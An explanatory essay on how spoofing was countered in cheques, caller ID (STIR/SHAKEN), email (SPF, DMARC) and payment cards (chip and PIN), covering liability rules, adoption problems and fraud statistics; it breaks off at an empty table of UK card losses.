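# How spoofed cheques, payment cards, email and caller ID were re-secured, and what that suggests for AI-mediated communication

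## What spoofing is, and how a repair is measured

Spoofing means making a message, call or payment appear to come from someone who did not send it. Examples include forged cheques, copied payment cards, emails with a false sender and calls that display a bank's number. Cheques, cards, email and phone calls all came into mass use with weak proof of who was using them, and in each case banks, companies or regulators added stronger proof after fraud had grown. Engineers are now building comparable proof for cloned voices, synthetic media and AI agents that act for people. We can judge that work against the recorded dates, costs and results of the older repairs.

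The repairs added authentication, which means checking that a message, call or payment comes from the party it names. Authentication does not show that the party is honest, and much confusion about whether a repair has worked comes from expecting it to.

### Why the channels were open to forgery

A cheque is a written order telling a bank to pay someone from the signer's account, and a handwritten signature is the proof that the order is genuine. The bank may hold a specimen signature, but comparing the two takes a clerk's time and few people do it. A shopkeeper who accepts the cheque has no specimen. The magnetic stripe on a payment card has a different weakness. Its account number, expiry date and short check code stay the same from one purchase to the next, so any device that can read the stripe collects everything a thief needs to make a copy that a terminal cannot distinguish from the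 original.

An email carries two sender addresses. Mail servers exchange one, which works like the return address on an envelope, and the reader sees the other in the From line. Neither had to be true. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, noted that the existing protocols put no restriction on the first address. The second is whatever the sender enters.

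The telephone network once had some protection against false caller numbers, but lost it. *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014) describes how carriers trusted one another to report the caller's number accurately, with no cryptographic check. That worked while carriers were few, easy to identify and within reach of legal sanctions. On an ordinary landline, the subscriber could not change the number because the local exchange generated it. An office switchboard could change it (Wang, Delavar and colleagues, *Spoofing Against Spoofing*, 2023), and the exchange usually accepted the altered number without checking.

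Internet calling gave the same power to anyone with the right software. The caller's program writes a number into a field much like the From field in an email, and once the first carrier lets the call through, later networks pass the number on. By then, companies other than the established carriers, some of them abroad, were also putting calls onto the network.

### Who sent it, may they use the name, and are they honest?

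A caller can display a number that belongs to another phone without deceiving anyone in a way that matters. Peterson and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who rings a patient from a mobile phone and wants the surgery's number to appear, and call centres that ring on behalf of a company and display the company's number. US law allows callers to change the displayed number unless they intend to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Knowing who placed a call is therefore not enough to determine whether they may use the number they show, and a system that required the phone and number to match would block the doctor's call.

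STIR/SHAKEN, the US system for signing calls, separates these two matters. The phone company attaches a signed statement, called an attestation, to the call at level A, B or C. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, sets out the levels in the proposed rules in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). At level A, the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. At level B, it knows the customer but has not verified that link. At level C, it has no relationship with the caller, typically because the call came from another network.

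None of the attestation levels indicates whether a caller is honest. A fraudster who rents a number under a real company name can properly receive an A. The FCC cites an industry filing in which 48% of illegal calls carried an A, though that figure includes both correct attestations for dishonest callers and incorrect attestations. When the US telephone industry traces a suspected illegal call back to its source, it records whether the call was signed. According to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, the originating company had signed the call in 65% of these tracebacks. In about 75 tracebacks, a spoofed number carried an A, so the attestation was false even if the signature was genuine.

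Wang and colleagues go further and argue that call signing authenticates the carrier but does not verify what the carrier says about its customer. That seems to describe the mechanism correctly. Signing still helps investigators, because a valid signature identifies the company that vouched for the call. But Peterson and colleagues had already warned that, even with signatures, robocallers can keep switching identities where numbers are cheap and the bodies that assign them do not check who is requesting them.

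### Digital signatures and certificates

A digital signature is a code that the sender makes with a secret key and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The sender's software condenses the message into a short fingerprint, then uses the secret key to compute the signature from it. The receiver's software recomputes the fingerprint from the message and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. The test fails if anyone has altered a digit of the message or made the signature without the secret key.

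An ink signature looks much the same on every cheque, which is why copying it works. A digital signature depends on the message, so it won't be valid if a thief attaches it to a different one. The thief can still resend the whole message unchanged. Designers guard against this by having the sender also sign the time or a one-off number, so the receiver can recognise a repeat.

A valid signature shows only that the signer holds a particular key. To learn whose key it is, the receiver needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a named party, issued by a body the receiver trusts. There were 11 such bodies for US telephone calls in April 2026. Their certificates expire, so phone companies must keep renewing them. Wang and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that other countries would all trust bodies chosen for the US system, which matters because many spoofed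 calls come from abroad.

A certificate also has to cover the name that people rely on. The certificates in SIP Identity, an earlier signing standard for internet calls, covered domain names, such as a phone company's internet address, but the person answering saw a telephone number. With the help of a complicit signing service, a caller could claim almost any number and still pass the check. Equipment at the borders between networks also rewrote parts of each call's set-up message, which broke the signature on legitimate calls. Peterson and colleagues say these two faults kept the standard from spreading.

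Some authentication methods don't use signatures. SPF, the method in Kitterman's document, checks whether the domain's owner has authorised the mail server that sent the message. People can make a similar check by hand when a call seems suspicious. The British regulator Ofcom has advised them to hang up and ring the number themselves, and Wang and colleagues built prototypes that automate this.

### Why nobody wants to go first

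Signing messages does little for a sender until receivers check signatures, because forgers can leave their messages unsigned and receivers will still accept them. Receivers, in turn, gain little from checking until most senders sign. Ozment and Schechter (2006) give a simple model of this problem in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*. Each user has a fixed cost *c* of adopting and receives a benefit *b* that rises or stays the same as others adopt. Users adopt only when *b* exceeds *c*. If *b* is below *c* for everyone at the start, nobody adopts, even where a whole group would be better off if they adopted together.

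Authentication is also harder to rely on when only some honest senders sign their messages. If all of them signed, receivers could treat any unsigned message as a forgery, but until then it may be genuine. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned message in Alice's name. He should throw it away if Alice signs everything, but he should probably read it if she has never signed anything. If he accepts all unsigned messages, he loses the main benefit of checking signatures, and if he rejects them all, he loses genuine messages from people who don't sign.

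Bob needs a secure way to learn whether Alice has adopted a security protocol, and Ozment and Schechter found in 2006 that the internet had no general one. The email standard DMARC later came close to providing one. Its current version, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), lets a domain owner publish a preference for how receivers should handle messages that fail the check.

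Even a willing receiver may find that checking does more harm than good at first. *Optional Security Is Not An Option* (Trammell, 2018) attributes the poor record of optional security protocols partly to uncertain incentives and partly to the base-rate fallacy, which means forgetting how rare attacks are when interpreting an alarm. In an invented example, 10 out of 10,000 messages are forged and unsigned, and another 1,000 are genuine but unsigned. A receiver who rejects everything unsigned stops 10 forgeries but loses 1,000 genuine messages, and most people would switch that filter off.

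### From signed to arriving signed

The share of senders who sign can be very different from the share of messages that arrive signed. In another invented example, phone companies sign 85% of calls, and 60% of routes keep the signature. The rest lose it because some older equipment cannot carry it. Of 1,000 calls, 850 start out signed, and 850 × 0.60 = 510 arrive signed. Coverage, the share of real traffic that arrives with authentication the receiver can check, is therefore 51%.

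The other 490 calls arrive without signatures. Phone companies never signed 150 of them, and the other 340 lost their signatures on the way, but the receiver cannot tell which are which. In this example, fixing every route that drops signatures would raise coverage from 51% to 85%, while getting every company to sign would raise it only to 60%.

The multiplication assumes that signed and unsigned calls travel over the same mix of routes, which is doubtful. TNS (2026), a company that analyses call traffic, found that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers in 2025 was signed and verified, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. (The 85% matches the invented figure by coincidence.) A single national average hides this gap between large and small carriers.

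Many call signatures have been lost in transit. Wang and colleagues cite statistics from soon after the US mandate of 2022 in which companies signed nearly 70% of outbound internet calls, but only 15–24% of calls arrived with a valid signature. If both figures describe roughly the same traffic, only a fifth to a third of signatures arrived intact. This has since improved. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts the share of calls arriving signed at 54.8%, the highest the company had seen. The data come from the hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus' software, so the national figure could differ.

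### Enforcement and fraud

None of these percentages measures what happens to a call or message that fails a check. Enforcement means rejecting, blocking or quarantining it instead of only recording the failure. A channel can have wide adoption and almost no enforcement. Under the DMARC standard, according to the email-security vendor DMARCguard (2026), a domain owner who asks receivers to take no action is in monitoring mode, and enforcement begins with a request to quarantine or reject. A count of domains that have published a DMARC record includes domains in monitoring mode, whose owners have not asked receivers to stop forgeries.

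With telephone calls, the gap lasted for years. In May 2026, six years after its first order on call signing, the FCC finally proposed requiring phone companies to block unsigned calls that reach them over internet connections, with exceptions for emergency and other public safety calls. In the same document, it raised Bob's problem by asking how many legitimate calls such a rule would block.

Another measure is fraud itself, which the repair was meant to reduce. Total losses can rise because people spend more, so card statistics often give losses as a share of spending, in basis points. One basis point is one hundredth of one per cent, or one cent lost per 100 dollars spent. A falling rate in one place can also reflect displacement, the movement of fraud to a less protected channel or place. A chip that stops copied cards from working at a shop terminal does not protect a card number typed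 into a website. Card-present fraud, which uses a physical card at a terminal, therefore needs to be counted separately from card-not-present fraud, which uses card details online, by phone or by post.

### Four dates for each channel

Four dates work well enough for comparing repairs as different as a bank's and a phone company's. The first is when people recognised the fraud as a crisis, meaning that banks, legislators or regulators began to treat it as a problem for the whole channel. This is often much later than the first known fraud, and choosing it takes more judgement than choosing the other three dates.

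The second is the arrival of a usable standard, meaning a published method that organisations could deploy. Formal status is a poor guide to when this happened. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued DMARC as an informational document in 2015. It moved the protocol to its standards track only on 20 May 2026, as *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports, so using that date would place DMARC's arrival at least eleven years too late. For SIP Identity, the specification's date is too early, because the specification existed long before anyone had a workable way to sign for a telephone number.

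The third is the first binding rule or penalty, dated from when it takes effect. Statutes and regulators' orders count, but advice and voluntary pledges do not. Private rules also count if they have financial consequences. Examples are a liability shift, which moves fraud losses to the party that has not adopted the safer method, and a large email provider's refusal to deliver unauthenticated mail.

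The last date is when protection reaches most traffic, meaning that more than half of real calls, messages or payments arrive with authentication the receiver can check. This date can depend on what counts as protection. According to TransNexus, more than half of US telephone calls arrived with some kind of signature by August 2026, but only 33.8% arrived with an A-level attestation.

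## Cheques, 1762 to 2026

US courts still decide who pays for a forged cheque by a rule from a 1762 English case, *Price v. Neal*. The case involved two bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay that work much like cheques but need not involve a bank. Both bills ordered John Price to pay and appeared to be signed by Sutton. Price paid them, then discovered that the signatures were forged. According to Quimbee's *Price v. Neal*, a summary for law students, the forger was Lee, who was later hanged. Price sued to get the money back from Neal, who had received it without knowing of the forgery.

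The judge, Lord Mansfield, decided for Neal. He reasoned that whoever receives an order to pay ought to know the handwriting of the person giving it. The US Supreme Court repeated the point in a judgment available on Justia, and quoted Mansfield's view that Neal could keep the money with a clear conscience.

Price had a weaker case on one of the two bills, because he had written "Accepted" on it before Neal took it, and Neal had relied on his word. He had given no such assurance on the other bill before he paid it. Counsel in a later New York case stressed this difference, in the argument printed in Cetient's *National Park Bank v. Ninth National Bank*, but Mansfield had treated the two bills alike. His rule therefore covers a bank that simply pays a cheque, which is all banks normally do with one.

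### How US law divides the loss

The rule is still in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the US states have enacted in nearly identical form. Article 3 covers cheques and similar documents, and Article 4 covers bank deposits and collections. Two banks usually handle a cheque. The paying bank holds the account of the person who wrote it, and the depositing bank takes it from the person who deposits it.

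Under the Code, a bank may charge a customer's account only for cheques that the customer authorised, so it normally has to refund a forged or altered one. Which of the two banks then bears the loss depends on whether the cheque was altered or forged. An altered cheque is a genuine one that was changed after the customer issued it, such as by adding a new payee or amount. A forged cheque lacks an authorised signature. The Federal Reserve's *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks* (2018) explains that the depositing bank typically bears the loss on an altered cheque and the paying bank on a forged one.

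This split comes from the promises a depositing bank makes when it asks for payment. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 4-208*, the bank guarantees that the cheque has not been altered, but on the signature it guarantees only that it knows of no forgery. A bank that suspected nothing has therefore kept its promise about the signature, even if the signature is false.

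The usual justification is that each bank should be liable for the fraud it is better placed to notice. The paying bank has a specimen of its customer's signature. The depositing bank can see the paper, and may know that the person at the counter has never paid in such a large sum before.

The paying bank can also try to recover the money as a payment made by mistake, even if the bank was careless, but this seldom helps. The claim would succeed against the forger if the bank could find him. According to the official comment printed with the D.C. Code, however, it fails against anyone who took the cheque in good faith and gave value for it, and there is usually such a person in the chain.

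### One stolen cheque, two outcomes

Suppose a firm called Alder writes a cheque for $8,000 to its supplier, Birch, and posts it, but a thief steals it from the mail. Alder has its account at Park Bank, and the thief has one at Dale Bank.

In the altered version, the thief dissolves the ink of Birch's name with a solvent, writes in his own and leaves Alder's genuine signature alone. He deposits the cheque at Dale, withdraws the cash and disappears. Park has meanwhile paid Dale and taken $8,000 from Alder's account. When Birch asks where its money is, Alder complains to Park, which refunds Alder. Park then claims the $8,000 from Dale, and Dale bears the loss because it had guaranteed that nobody had altered the cheque.

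In the counterfeit version, the thief uses the stolen cheque as a pattern to print a new one, with his own name as payee and a copy of Alder's signature. Events run as before until Park has refunded Alder, but this time Park has no claim on Dale and bears the loss. The new cheque was never altered, since it was printed with the thief's name on it, and Dale did not know that the signature was false.

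A case over a counterfeit cheque reached a federal appeals court in 2016. A lawyer had deposited the cheque in his firm's trust account and wired most of the money to a fraudster in Japan. The paying bank tried to recover the money from the depositing bank and from the Federal Reserve Bank that had passed the cheque along, but failed against both, according to LexisNexis' *Loss In Counterfeit Check Scam Lands On Shoulders Of Payor Bank* (2016).

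An altered cheque and a good counterfeit can look the same on a screen. In *Wachovia Bank, N.A. v. Foster Bancshares, Inc* (2006, FindLaw), a customer of Foster Bank named Choi deposited a cheque for $133,026 that the company MediaEdge had originally made out to someone else. She withdrew the money and vanished. Wachovia, the paying bank, had routinely destroyed the paper cheque and kept only an image. Foster argued that Choi might have printed a perfect copy, in which case Wachovia should pay.

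Judge Richard Posner ruled that if the evidence was evenly balanced, the paying bank should win. Changing the payee's name was "the classic alteration", and Foster, the depositing bank, had offered no evidence that copying whole cheques had become a common fraud. Posner agreed with Foster that a freshly printed cheque has no smudge or scratch for the depositing bank to notice, which weakens the old reason for making that bank pay. But the size of the deposit, $133,026, might alone have prompted Foster to hold the money for longer.

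Another appeals court reached the opposite result on similar facts in the same year. The Federal Reserve settled the matter with a rule that took effect in January 2019. If two banks have exchanged only an image and can't tell whether the cheque was altered or counterfeited, the law now presumes it was altered. The depositing bank can avoid the loss by showing that a counterfeit is more likely, and the presumption no longer applies if someone produces the original cheque for all sides to examine. Originals will rarely be available, because by the start of 2017 more than 99.99% of the cheques that the Reserve Banks received came to them electronically. So if Park and Dale have only an image of Alder's cheque, Dale pays unless it can show that the thief probably printed a new one.

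### Careless customers

Account holders lose some of this protection if their own carelessness helped the thief. The official comment to another section of the D.C. Code gives the example of an employer who signs cheques with a rubber stamp and keeps it in an unlocked drawer with the blank cheques. In another example, a company types a cheque for $10 but leaves wide gaps, and the payee adds "thousand" after "ten" and three zeros after the figure. If a court finds that the company failed to take ordinary care, its bank may charge the company the full $10,000. The principle comes from another English case, *Young v. Grote* (1827).

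Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-406*, a careless bank shares the loss, which the court divides according to how far each side's carelessness contributed to it. Suppose Alder left its stamp in the drawer and a court puts three quarters of the blame on Alder and a quarter on Park. Alder would lose $6,000 of the $8,000, and Park would lose $2,000. Each side would have to prove the other's carelessness.

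Customers also have to read their statements. Under the version published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, a customer who does not report a forged signature or an alteration within a year loses the claim, even if the bank was careless. Banks can shorten this period in the account agreement, for example to 30 days, according to LexisNexis (2018).

Under the Code's definition of ordinary care, a bank that processes cheques by machine need not examine the signature on each one, provided that it follows its own procedures and these do not differ unreasonably from general banking practice. The paying bank still bears the loss on a forgery because it is supposed to know its customer's signature, but it may lawfully stop comparing signatures if it decides that doing so costs more than the forgeries. Most banks made that decision once machines sorted the cheques.

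### Magnetic ink numbering

The odd-looking numerals along the bottom of a cheque are a typeface called E-13B, printed in magnetic ink. Bankers chose it. In 1954 the American Bankers Association (ABA), the US banks' trade body, began work through its Bank Management Committee, which appointed a technical committee on handling cheques by machine. The Bank Management Committee saw a demonstration of magnetic reading in July 1956, and the ABA called in the machine manufacturers that September. The manufacturers recommended E-13B unanimously in November 1958, and the ABA adopted it a month later and published the specification in April 1959. The foreword to ANSI's *Print Specifications for Magnetic Ink Character Recognition* (1971) gives most of this history. (ANSI is the American National Standards Institute, which later turned the bankers' specification into a national standard.)

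A reading machine magnetises the ink and passes it under a magnetic head, which produces a different pattern of voltage for each character. The fourteen characters are ten digits and four symbols, and the specification allows their edges to stray by no more than about 0.0015 of an inch. Magnetism suited cheques because the head senses only the magnetic ink, so people's stamps and scribbles don't interfere with the reading. SMECC's *SRI ERMA History* adds that the head could detect a second cheque stapled behind the first.

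Nearly all cheques carried the bank's number in magnetic ink before anyone faced a penalty for omitting it. In an April 1967 survey, only 2% of the items reaching the Reserve Banks lacked the number, with the share ranging from about 0.5% in Boston to 6.4% in St. Louis (Federal Reserve, 1967). On 1 September 1967, about eight years after the ABA published its specification, the Reserve Banks stopped handling items without the number as cheques. These items went through a slower process instead, in which the sending bank received no credit until the paying bank had paid, and collection charges might apply.

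The problem Ozment and Schechter described, in which nobody gains by going first, hardly applied to cheques. A machine could sort 60,000 numbered cheques an hour, compared with about 1,500 an hour on the equipment used for the rest. Every cheque a bank issues comes back to it for payment, so a bank that numbered its own cheques could probably start saving labour before its competitors numbered theirs. The Federal Reserve's rule was needed only to bring in the last few per cent.

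None of this helped show who had written a cheque. The number identifies a bank and an account, it is the same on every cheque from that account, and anyone with magnetic ink can print it. In the 1960s, customers who had run out of cheques sometimes borrowed another bank's cheque, crossed out the printed name and wrote in their own bank's. The machines read the magnetic number and not the handwriting, so they sent the cheque to the crossed-out bank.

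### Positive pay

Positive pay is the closest thing US cheques have to authentication. Alder writes cheque number 1042 for $8,000, and on the same day its accounting software sends Park Bank a file with the number, date and amount of every cheque Alder has issued. When a cheque drawn on Alder's account arrives, Park's computer looks for an entry with the same number and amount. If it finds one, Park pays the cheque and marks the entry as used, so that a second cheque numbered 1042 will not pass. If it finds none, Park shows Alder an image of the cheque and asks whether to pay or return it. Alder often has to answer within hours, because a paying bank has only until midnight on the next banking day to return a cheque. If Alder doesn't answer, Park follows an instruction they agreed beforehand.

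The proof that a cheque is genuine no longer depends on the paper. A thief who steals a cheque from a letterbox can copy everything on it, but he cannot add an entry to Alder's file. A counterfeit with an invented number fails the check, and so does a copy of cheque 1042 made out for a larger sum.

A cheque with the right number and amount but the wrong payee can still pass positive pay. This happened to Wal-Mart when a thief stole a cheque for $563,288.95 from the mail, changed the payee's name and deposited it at Asia Bank in New York. Wachovia, the paying bank, paid it even though the account had positive pay. BankersOnline, a compliance site for banks, reports that the appeals court let Wachovia recover from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, which had passed the cheque on. The court applied the ordinary rule for altered cheques, and positive pay made no difference. Many banks have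 since added payee matching, which uses software to read the name from the cheque image and compare it with the firm's list. It works better on printed names than on handwritten ones.

Positive pay does not show whether the firm should have written the cheque. If a swindler persuades Alder's accounts department to pay a false invoice, the cheque goes on the list and the bank pays it.

The firm pays for positive pay, usually through a monthly fee and sometimes a charge per item, and its staff have to record every cheque, including those written by hand. Households write too few cheques to make that worthwhile. The law already makes a bank refund the victim of a forged cheque, so much of the benefit of positive pay goes to the banks, even though customers pay for it.

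Banks have used contracts to change this. An account agreement may require a firm that declines positive pay to bear the losses the service would have prevented. In *Cincinnati Insurance Company v. Wachovia Bank* (2010), a federal court in Minnesota enforced such a clause after a food company had declined the service and lost a cheque to a thief. These clauses shift liability by private agreement, as card networks later did with shops that lacked chip terminals, but here the liability falls on the bank's own customer. *Contracting Around Finality*, by Grengs and Adams, argues for more freedom of this sort, and would make the rule in *Price v. Neal* a default that the parties could replace by agreement.

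No general US rule requires banks to offer positive pay or customers to use it. In 2021, India's central bank required banks to offer a similar service for cheques of 50,000 rupees or more, but let customers decide whether to use it.

### Britain's guarantee card and image clearing

Shopkeepers had no specimen signature to check a cheque against and could not tell whether it would be paid, so from the 1960s British banks issued cheque guarantee cards. The customer signed the cheque in front of the shopkeeper, who compared the signature with the one on the card and wrote the card's number on the back of the cheque. If the shopkeeper did this properly, the bank promised to pay up to a fixed limit, in later years usually £50, £100 or £250, and so took over the loss. A thief who stole the card and chequebook together could practise the signature and write guaranteed cheques. As shoppers moved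 to debit cards, the guarantee lost its purpose, and the banks closed the scheme in June 2011.

In October 2017, British banks began introducing image clearing, in which they send each other a picture of the cheque instead of the paper. Customers can use the money by the end of the next weekday, compared with up to six weekdays under the old process. Faster clearing gives fraudsters less time to exploit a deposit that will later bounce, but the picture doesn't capture some of the features that make paper hard to forge, such as watermarks.

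### The return of cheque fraud after 2020

Americans wrote more than 40 billion cheques in 2000 and about 11 billion in 2021, according to CU Times' *Federal Reserve Seeks Input on Future of Its Check Processing Services* (2025). Fraud did not decline with cheque use. US banks, which must report suspected crimes to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), filed more than 350,000 reports of possible cheque fraud in 2021, up 23% on the year before, and more than 680,000 in 2022, according to CU Times' *Reported Nationwide Check Fraud Schemes Have Surged, FinCEN Data Shows* (2023). Some of the rise may reflect more diligent reporting, but a near doubling in one year is hard to explain that way.

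Much of the new fraud began with stolen mail. A stolen cheque gives a thief a genuine signature, an account number and a bank's routing number. Thieves also robbed postal workers, often for the keys that open street collection boxes. The Postal Inspection Service counted 412 robberies of mail carriers on duty in the year to October 2022, and 305 in the first half of the 2023 fiscal year.

FinCEN received 15,417 reports on mail theft between 27 February and 31 August 2023, covering more than $688 million, or nearly $45,000 per report. The total includes failed attempts, so it overstates what banks and their customers lost. A full year at that pace would equal only about 0.005% of the $27 trillion that Americans paid by cheque in 2021, though that counts only the fraud that banks traced to the mail and reported.

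In 44% of the cases, thieves altered the stolen cheque and deposited it, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Reports Check Fraud Amounting to $688 Million Over Six Month Period* (2024). They often did this by cheque washing, using solvents to remove the ink of the payee's name or the amount while leaving the signature. In 26% they used the cheque as a template for counterfeits, and in 20% they signed it fraudulently.

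Foster Bank lost in 2006 partly because it had no evidence that thieves commonly copied whole cheques. By 2023, copying accounted for 26% of mail-theft cases and alteration for 44%. The presumption of alteration is therefore still the better guess when nobody can tell which happened, but it now probably makes depositing banks pay for a fair number of counterfeits that the paying bank should have covered.

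A thief can also withdraw the money before the fraud is noticed, because a 1987 law requires US banks to make deposits available promptly, while the firm that wrote the cheque may suspect nothing until its supplier complains weeks later. A washed cheque will pass basic positive pay if its number and amount are unchanged.

Firms still encounter cheque fraud often. In annual surveys by the Association for Financial Professionals, a US body for corporate finance staff, 63% of organisations reported actual or attempted cheque fraud in 2024 and 58% in 2025. The surveys count each affected firm once, however many bad cheques it saw, so the lower figure does not show that losses fell.

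### Retirement as a remedy

A government can also prevent cheque fraud by no longer issuing cheques. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the US Treasury to stop issuing paper cheques by 30 September, as far as the law allowed, with exceptions for people who could not use electronic payments. According to the order, a Treasury cheque was 16 times more likely than an electronic payment to be reported lost or stolen, returned as undeliverable, or altered. That figure combines fraud with problems such as wrong addresses, so it is better evidence of unreliable post than of forgery.

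In December 2025 the Federal Reserve asked the public what it should do with its own cheque services. The Reserve Banks could invest heavily in modernising them, stop investing in them, simplify them or wind them down. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine links the request to the March order in *Fed Requests Input, Looks to Change Check Services* (2025). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, refused to support the request because it seemed to her to favour winding the services down. In her *Statement on the Request for Information and Comment* (2025), she pointed out that cheques made up only about 5% of noncash payments by number in 2021, but about 21% by value.

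Her figures of $27 trillion for 11 billion cheques give an average of about $2,450, which looks more like rent and suppliers' invoices than groceries. The burden would probably fall on people who make such payments. They would have to switch to bank transfers or cards, and some of the fraud would presumably move there too.

In 2009 the Payments Council, an industry body, announced that it would abolish cheques in Britain by closing the central clearing system in October 2018. It dropped the plan in July 2011 after objections on behalf of older people and charities. Image clearing for cheques began in 2017.

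Comments on the American request were due by 9 March 2026. On that day The Clearing House, a bank-owned company that runs payment systems, and the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, filed their *Joint response to Federal Reserve RFI* (Ruwe, 2026). The Federal Reserve (2025) had called its request preliminary and promised to ask for comments again before adopting any change likely to have significant long-term effects on the payment system.

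## Chip and PIN in France and Britain

As people stopped writing cheques, many switched to payment cards, whose magnetic stripes thieves could copy cheaply. Banks responded by putting a computer chip in the card, and French banks did so first. According to BNP Paribas' *Smart cards, a French invention that revolutionised payments (2/2)*, France had a national chip-card payment system in 1984, and the cards spread throughout the country in 1988. By 1993 every bank card issued in France had a chip.

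Most French card payments also required a PIN, a short secret number that the customer types in. American Banker's *French card group sees fraud drop 45%* reports that French fraud losses dropped from $65 million to $36 million in one year of the early 1990s, while spending on the cards rose by 7.6%. The fraud rate halved to 0.04%, about a quarter of the rate at Visa and MasterCard. Counterfeiting fell by 78%, but fraud on lost and stolen cards fell by only 29%. Chips make cards hard to copy, but a thief with a stolen card has the genuine chip, and a quarter of French card payments still needed no PIN.

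Stervinou (2015) recalled in *Monitoring Payment Fraud* that someone broke the security of the French chips in the late 1990s. The press reported it, consumer groups asked the central bank what was happening, and officials worried that the public would lose confidence in cards.

France built its system before any international standard existed. In the mid-1990s the card companies Europay, MasterCard and Visa wrote one, called EMV after their initials, so that chip cards from one country would work in another's terminals. By about 2002, banks had moved some 40 million of Europe's 180 million cards to EMV, according to The Grocer, a British trade magazine.

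### One chip payment, step by step

When a customer puts her card in a shop's terminal, the terminal reads her account details from the chip, along with a digital signature her bank made over them. The terminal checks the signature with the bank's public key, and a certificate from the card network shows that the key belongs to the bank. A thief who makes up a card number, or changes the details on a real card, cannot produce a valid signature.

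In static data authentication, the cheapest version of EMV, this signature is the same every time, so someone who copies the readable data onto another chip copies the signature too. In dynamic data authentication, a more expensive version, the terminal sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the card. A copied chip fails because it doesn't have that key.

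The customer then types her PIN. In British shops the terminal normally passes it to the chip, which compares it with the PIN it stores. This step is meant to stop thieves from using stolen cards, which are genuine and so pass the first check.

Finally, the chip, unlike a magnetic stripe, computes a code for each payment. It calculates the code from the amount, the date, a random number supplied by the terminal and other details of the payment, using a secret key that it shares only with the bank. The terminal sends the code to the bank, which repeats the calculation and compares the results. They will not match if a thief changes £40 to £400, or records the code and sends it again with a new payment.

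This last check also exposes a copied static card, but only if the terminal contacts the bank before the customer leaves. Most of Britain's first 100 million or so cards were static, according to American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections*. British banks accepted these cheaper cards and compensated for their weakness by requiring bank approval for nearly all shop payments. Their trade association, APACS (the Association for Payment Clearing Services), said it knew of no case in which thieves had exploited the weakness.

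The banks also left a magnetic stripe on every chip card so that their customers could pay in the United States and other countries whose terminals did not read chips. A thief who copied the stripe could make a card that worked in those countries, and if he had also seen the customer type her PIN, he could use the copied card to withdraw cash.

### The British programme

Britain had already cut its card fraud rate once without chips. Levi and Handley (2002) traced British card fraud from 1991 to 2000 and put the rate at 0.145% of spending, less than half its 1991 level, although it had risen in the last two years. Losses reached £411 million in 2001, up 30% in a year. In 2002 APACS forecast that losses would pass £800 million by 2005 without chip and PIN. 2002 is therefore a fair date for the crisis, and the EMV standard had existed for more than five years by then.

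Chip cards and chip terminals are of little use without each other, so neither banks nor shops had much reason to go first. APACS and the retailers therefore ran a joint programme, with targets for both. American Banker reported that the goal for the end of 2004 was to have chip and PIN on more than 80% of Britain's 110 million cards and in use for more than half of the six billion card payments a year. Another target was for more than 90% of cardholders to have heard of the change. APACS planned a public trial with chains including Dixons, Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's.

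The programme publicised a single date, 14 February 2006, from which customers had to use their PIN in any shop equipped for it. Until then, they could still sign.

According to the trade magazine Building, APACS estimated the total cost at £1.1 billion, including more than £1 for each chip. At that price, chips for about 140 million cards would cost only a little over £140 million, so most of the money must have gone on terminals, bank systems, postage and publicity.

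It is less clear how banks and shops split the cost. The British Retail Consortium, which represents shops, put the cost of moving to chip and PIN at £350 million. If that figure is part of the £1.1 billion, shops paid a little under a third. Retailers thought this unfair. "The benefits are more for the banks," Simon Lane, finance director of the supermarket chain Safeway, told The Grocer.

The liability shift of 1 January 2005 changed that calculation. Until then, the bank normally covered a fraudulent card payment in a shop. Afterwards, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the shop had to cover it if the customer's card had a chip and a chip and PIN terminal would have prevented the fraud. For example, if a thief copied the stripe of a chip card and used the copy to buy a £500 television, a shop that swiped it on an old terminal now lost the £500, because a chip terminal would have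 required the chip. The Grocer had estimated retailers' total exposure at about £200 million a year. On that estimate, £350 million of new equipment would pay for itself in under two years, though the shift probably covered less fraud than that.

Many shops still missed the deadline. Shortly afterwards, the payment-software company Retail Logic visited 498 retailers in ten towns and found that 51% had not adopted chip and PIN. In Oxford, only 38% had adopted it, according to Finextra's *Half of UK retailers still not using chip and PIN*. Retail Logic counted each shop equally, regardless of how many tills it had.

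*Fraudwatch* (2006), a sceptical post on the Financial Cryptography blog, quotes APACS's announcement that by August 2006 about 850,000 tills (87%) had been upgraded and 130 million cards (92%) were chip and PIN. Security World Market (2007) reported that the shares had reached 98% of tills and 97% of cards by January 2007. Part of the rise in the share of tills is due to a smaller total, because APACS seems to have lowered its estimate of how many tills there were. The 850,000 tills in 2006 were 87% of about 977,000, while the 900,000 in January 2007 were 98% of about 918,000. Measured against the earlier total, the January share would be about 92%.

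We can estimate coverage in shops by multiplying the shares of chip cards and chip tills, as for signed phone calls. For August 2006, this gives 0.87 × 0.92, or about 80% of card payments in shops, if both were evenly spread. Chip and PIN had therefore reached most card payments in shops within 20 months of the liability shift. The estimate excludes payments online, by phone and by post, which the chip did not protect.

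### Losses before and after

The banks' trade bodies publish the fraud losses on British cards each year. The figures below for 2004 to 2008 come from Electronic Payments International, a trade magazine, and those for 2010 from PYMNTS (2011). Those for the latest full year come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, which now represents the banks. Identity theft here means opening or taking over a card account in someone else's name.

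| Losses, £ million | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
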